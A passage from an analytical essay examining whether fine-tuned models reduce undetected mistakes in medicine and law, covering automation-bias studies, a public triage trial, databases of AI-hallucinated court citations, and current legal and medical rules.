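Suppose fine-tuning cuts a model's errors from 5% to 2%, but the people checking it come to trust it more and catch 40% of its mistakes instead of 80%. For every 1,000 answers, this gives:

| | Wrong answers | Caught | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| After fine-tuning | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The model makes 60% fewer mistakes, but professionals checking its answers catch a smaller share of them, so undetected mistakes rise from 1.0% to 1.2% of answers. Professionals would have to catch at least half of the remaining mistakes to prevent this rise. For a layperson who can't check the answers, undetected mistakes fall from 5% to 2%, which is still higher than the rate for professionals.

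The catch rate can fall even when people check as carefully as before. Suppose the original 50 mistakes were 30 invented cases, of which lawyers caught 27, and 20 misreadings of real cases, of which they caught 13. If the new model never invents cases but misreads them as often as before, the catch rate falls from 80% to 65%, but only seven mistakes get through instead of ten. The number that get through rises only if people check less carefully or the model makes more of the mistakes that are hard to notice.

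There is good evidence that professionals accept wrong advice from software. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists read 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, while the figures for inexperienced radiologists were 79.7% and 19.8%.

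Doctors trained to evaluate a model's output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included this training. They diagnosed six written cases and were free to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. One group saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. It scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group that saw the original recommendations, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

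Neither experiment tested the illustration's assumption that people check a tool's advice less as the tool gets better. Both compared right advice with wrong advice from the same source. A direct test would give one group a fairly accurate tool and another group a very accurate one for several weeks, then plant the same mistakes in both. Older research makes the assumption plausible. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, found that people often follow automated advice without checking it, especially when they have a lot to attend to. People may therefore catch fewer mistakes in a busy clinic than in a quiet experiment.

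### When citations mislead the checker

Sources are meant to make a model's answers easier to check, and they usually do. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a retrieval system they built for dermatology, using Llama 4 Scout, a general model. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After each question, they saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

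The physicians' opinion of the sources made a large difference in both directions:

| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | A source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Trusting supported answers was sensible on average. When most of the physicians rating a question thought a source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But trusting supported answers fails when a source only appears to support a wrong one, and these mistakes take the most effort to find.

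The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random. Physicians who already found a wrong answer convincing may have been more willing to think its sources supported it. In that case, the support they saw in the sources would be partly a result of their trust, not the cause of it.

Seeing a model's reasoning may have a similar effect on trust. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians who rejected the model's visible reasoning ranked its final answer below first in 49 of 50 cases. When they preferred its reasoning, they ranked the answer first in 57.7% of cases. Rejecting bad reasoning is useful, but reasoning that looks good can still come with a wrong answer.

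Human checkers can remove right answers as well as wrong ones. CORA alone was right on about 87.5% of the 192 questions that three physicians rated (calculated from the figures above), which is more than the physicians achieved with its help across the whole study. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes the same pattern in randomised trials. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians with AI diagnosed better than physicians with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor's review makes a strong model's advice more accurate. It still has other reasons to require a review, such as having somebody who can examine the patient and notice what the question left out.

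### A trial with members of the public

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health have no professional to check the answer. In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had used chatbots for health information in the past year, and 41% of them said a major reason was to decide whether to see a professional.

The best test of whether language models help the public with medical decisions is a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and settled the right answers in advance. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, had to choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups each talked to a different general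 model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used their normal methods, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

The models did much better alone than with people:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one during a conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |
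| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% |

The people without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. None of these models was dependable enough for this use when compared with what people would otherwise have done, even though all three had the relevant medical knowledge.

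For GPT-4o, about half of the loss came before the model had mentioned any relevant condition. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. The participant supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent answers to similar messages. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in nearly the same words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

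The rest of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. The participants couldn't tell which to believe, and 38.7% of the conditions they finally named were right, only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

More medical knowledge would do little to reduce either loss, because Llama 3 alone named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time. Bean and colleagues included Llama 3 because developers were likely to build specialised medical models on it. Training a model to ask for missing symptoms might reduce the first loss, and training it to give one clear recommendation might reduce the second. Both behaviours are professional habits, so the trial gives some support to that part of premise 2. It doesn't show that fine-tuning would succeed, because the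 researchers didn't test a fine-tuned medical model.

The usual substitutes for a trial predicted these results poorly. On 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios. Developers who train a medical model against simulated patients could therefore improve its scores without helping the public.

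The trial is dated because the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. Newer models may also ask better questions and give clearer advice, which would matter more here than extra knowledge. Bean and colleagues expected newer and fine-tuned models to do better on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. The participants were also not ill. People in real pain might describe it more carefully, or they might be too frightened to describe it well.

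*CARE-Bench* reports that in a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases suitable for treatment at home. The study used written cases, with no human users, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers pose such cases affects how often the model seems to fail. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often real users get bad advice.

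The medical trial's results can't be applied directly to law. A patient has to notice and describe symptoms, whereas a tenant facing eviction can paste the whole notice into a chatbot. That could reduce the first kind of loss, though the notice won't show whether the landlord has already accepted late rent. A good test of premise 4 in either field would give one group of laypeople a specialised model, another its base model, and a third no model, then compare their decisions.

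### Invented cases in court records

Court decisions show what can happen when nobody checks a model's answers. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for relying on cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on content invented by AI.

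The database grew from about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

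The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. He told Robert that he set up the database to find out whether hallucinations were really an issue, and now says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

The fall is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. Since the database held only about 712 at the end of 2025, Charlotin must have added more than 200 of those earlier decisions after that date. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. Courts also take time to respond, so a decision in September may concern a brief filed in the spring.

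British figures don't show the same fall. Barrister Matthew Lee's list of confirmed and suspected UK cases grew from 76 entries in early September to 100 in late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*), though the increase depends partly on when he found the cases. By his provisional count, 64% of the entries involve people without a lawyer and 18% involve lawyers. Lee warns that these percentages don't establish which group makes more mistakes, because the list doesn't show how many people in each group used AI without incident.

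The same difficulty prevents anyone from working out a model's error rate from these counts. The number of decisions is roughly

$$D = N \times e \times (1-c) \times d$$

where $N$ is the number of filings that people prepared with AI, $e$ the share of drafts with a serious mistake, $c$ the share of those that the filer corrects, and $d$ the share of the rest that a court notices and writes about. The database gives only $D$.

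$D$ fell by 19% from the first quarter to the third. If the number of AI-assisted filings doubled in that time and courts noticed the same share of mistakes, the share of those filings with an uncorrected mistake fell by 59%. If the number of AI-assisted filings stayed the same but courts noticed half as large a share of mistakes, the share of filings with an uncorrected mistake rose by 63%. Surveys support the first explanation. Hicks cites one in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. More use and fewer decisions suggest that invented cases have become rarer per filing, though the survey doesn't cover people without lawyers.

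Some evidence also supports the second account. In February 2026 Elrod, writing for a US appeals court in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. The brief in that case had 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. Elrod also wrote that the problem was getting worse, but Charlotin's later figures don't support this, at least for mistakes that courts detect.

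Other errors are even harder to detect. Hicks also cites research by Harvey in which even the strongest models' briefs sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or omitted strong arguments from earlier filings. A judge has little reason to notice a missing argument, so such errors may never reach a database.

### What the rules require now

Courts have mostly answered these mistakes by applying lawyers' existing duties. In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer's staff used CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' product for lawyers, to draft a brief. He worked on the draft for six hours but did not verify its citations. The brief cited real cases, but it attributed two invented quotations to them and said the court had reversed a decision it had upheld. The judges refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from it and referred him for possible discipline.

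The lawyer said he was unfamiliar with the product, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. It wrote that the duty to verify citations and legal claims applies "no matter the tools attorneys use", and that lawyers must know a tool's weaknesses even when a trusted legal company sells it. The briefs predate the release of Thomson, Thomson Reuters' specialised model, so the case isn't evidence about that model.

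Some courts have considered special rules for AI. In the *Fletcher* opinion, Elrod explains that the Fifth Circuit had proposed making people certify that they had not used AI or that a human had checked its output. The court dropped the idea because its existing rules already required accurate filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that Florida, by contrast, has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

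In England, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal decided its first case about AI in August 2026. Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) describes how a foreign lawyer submitted non-existent cases and used AI again after the first errors were discovered. The tribunal struck him off the register. He also had a criminal conviction, but the tribunal said the AI use alone would have led to the same penalty.

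Medical rules depend more on what a product is for. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it is for health professionals and lets them review the basis of its recommendations so that they needn't rely mainly on the software. A tool that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. The review condition assumes that doctors will notice when the basis is poor, and the study by Chanda and colleagues is a reason to doubt that they reliably will.

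The European Union's AI Act will add duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including some medical devices. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

None of these rules sets a separate standard of accuracy for fine-tuned models. Lawyers must verify citations from a specialised model just as they must with a general chatbot. Fine-tuning can still matter indirectly under medical-device rules, because a developer that trains and markets a model for diagnosis is more likely to need approval than one that sells a general chatbot.
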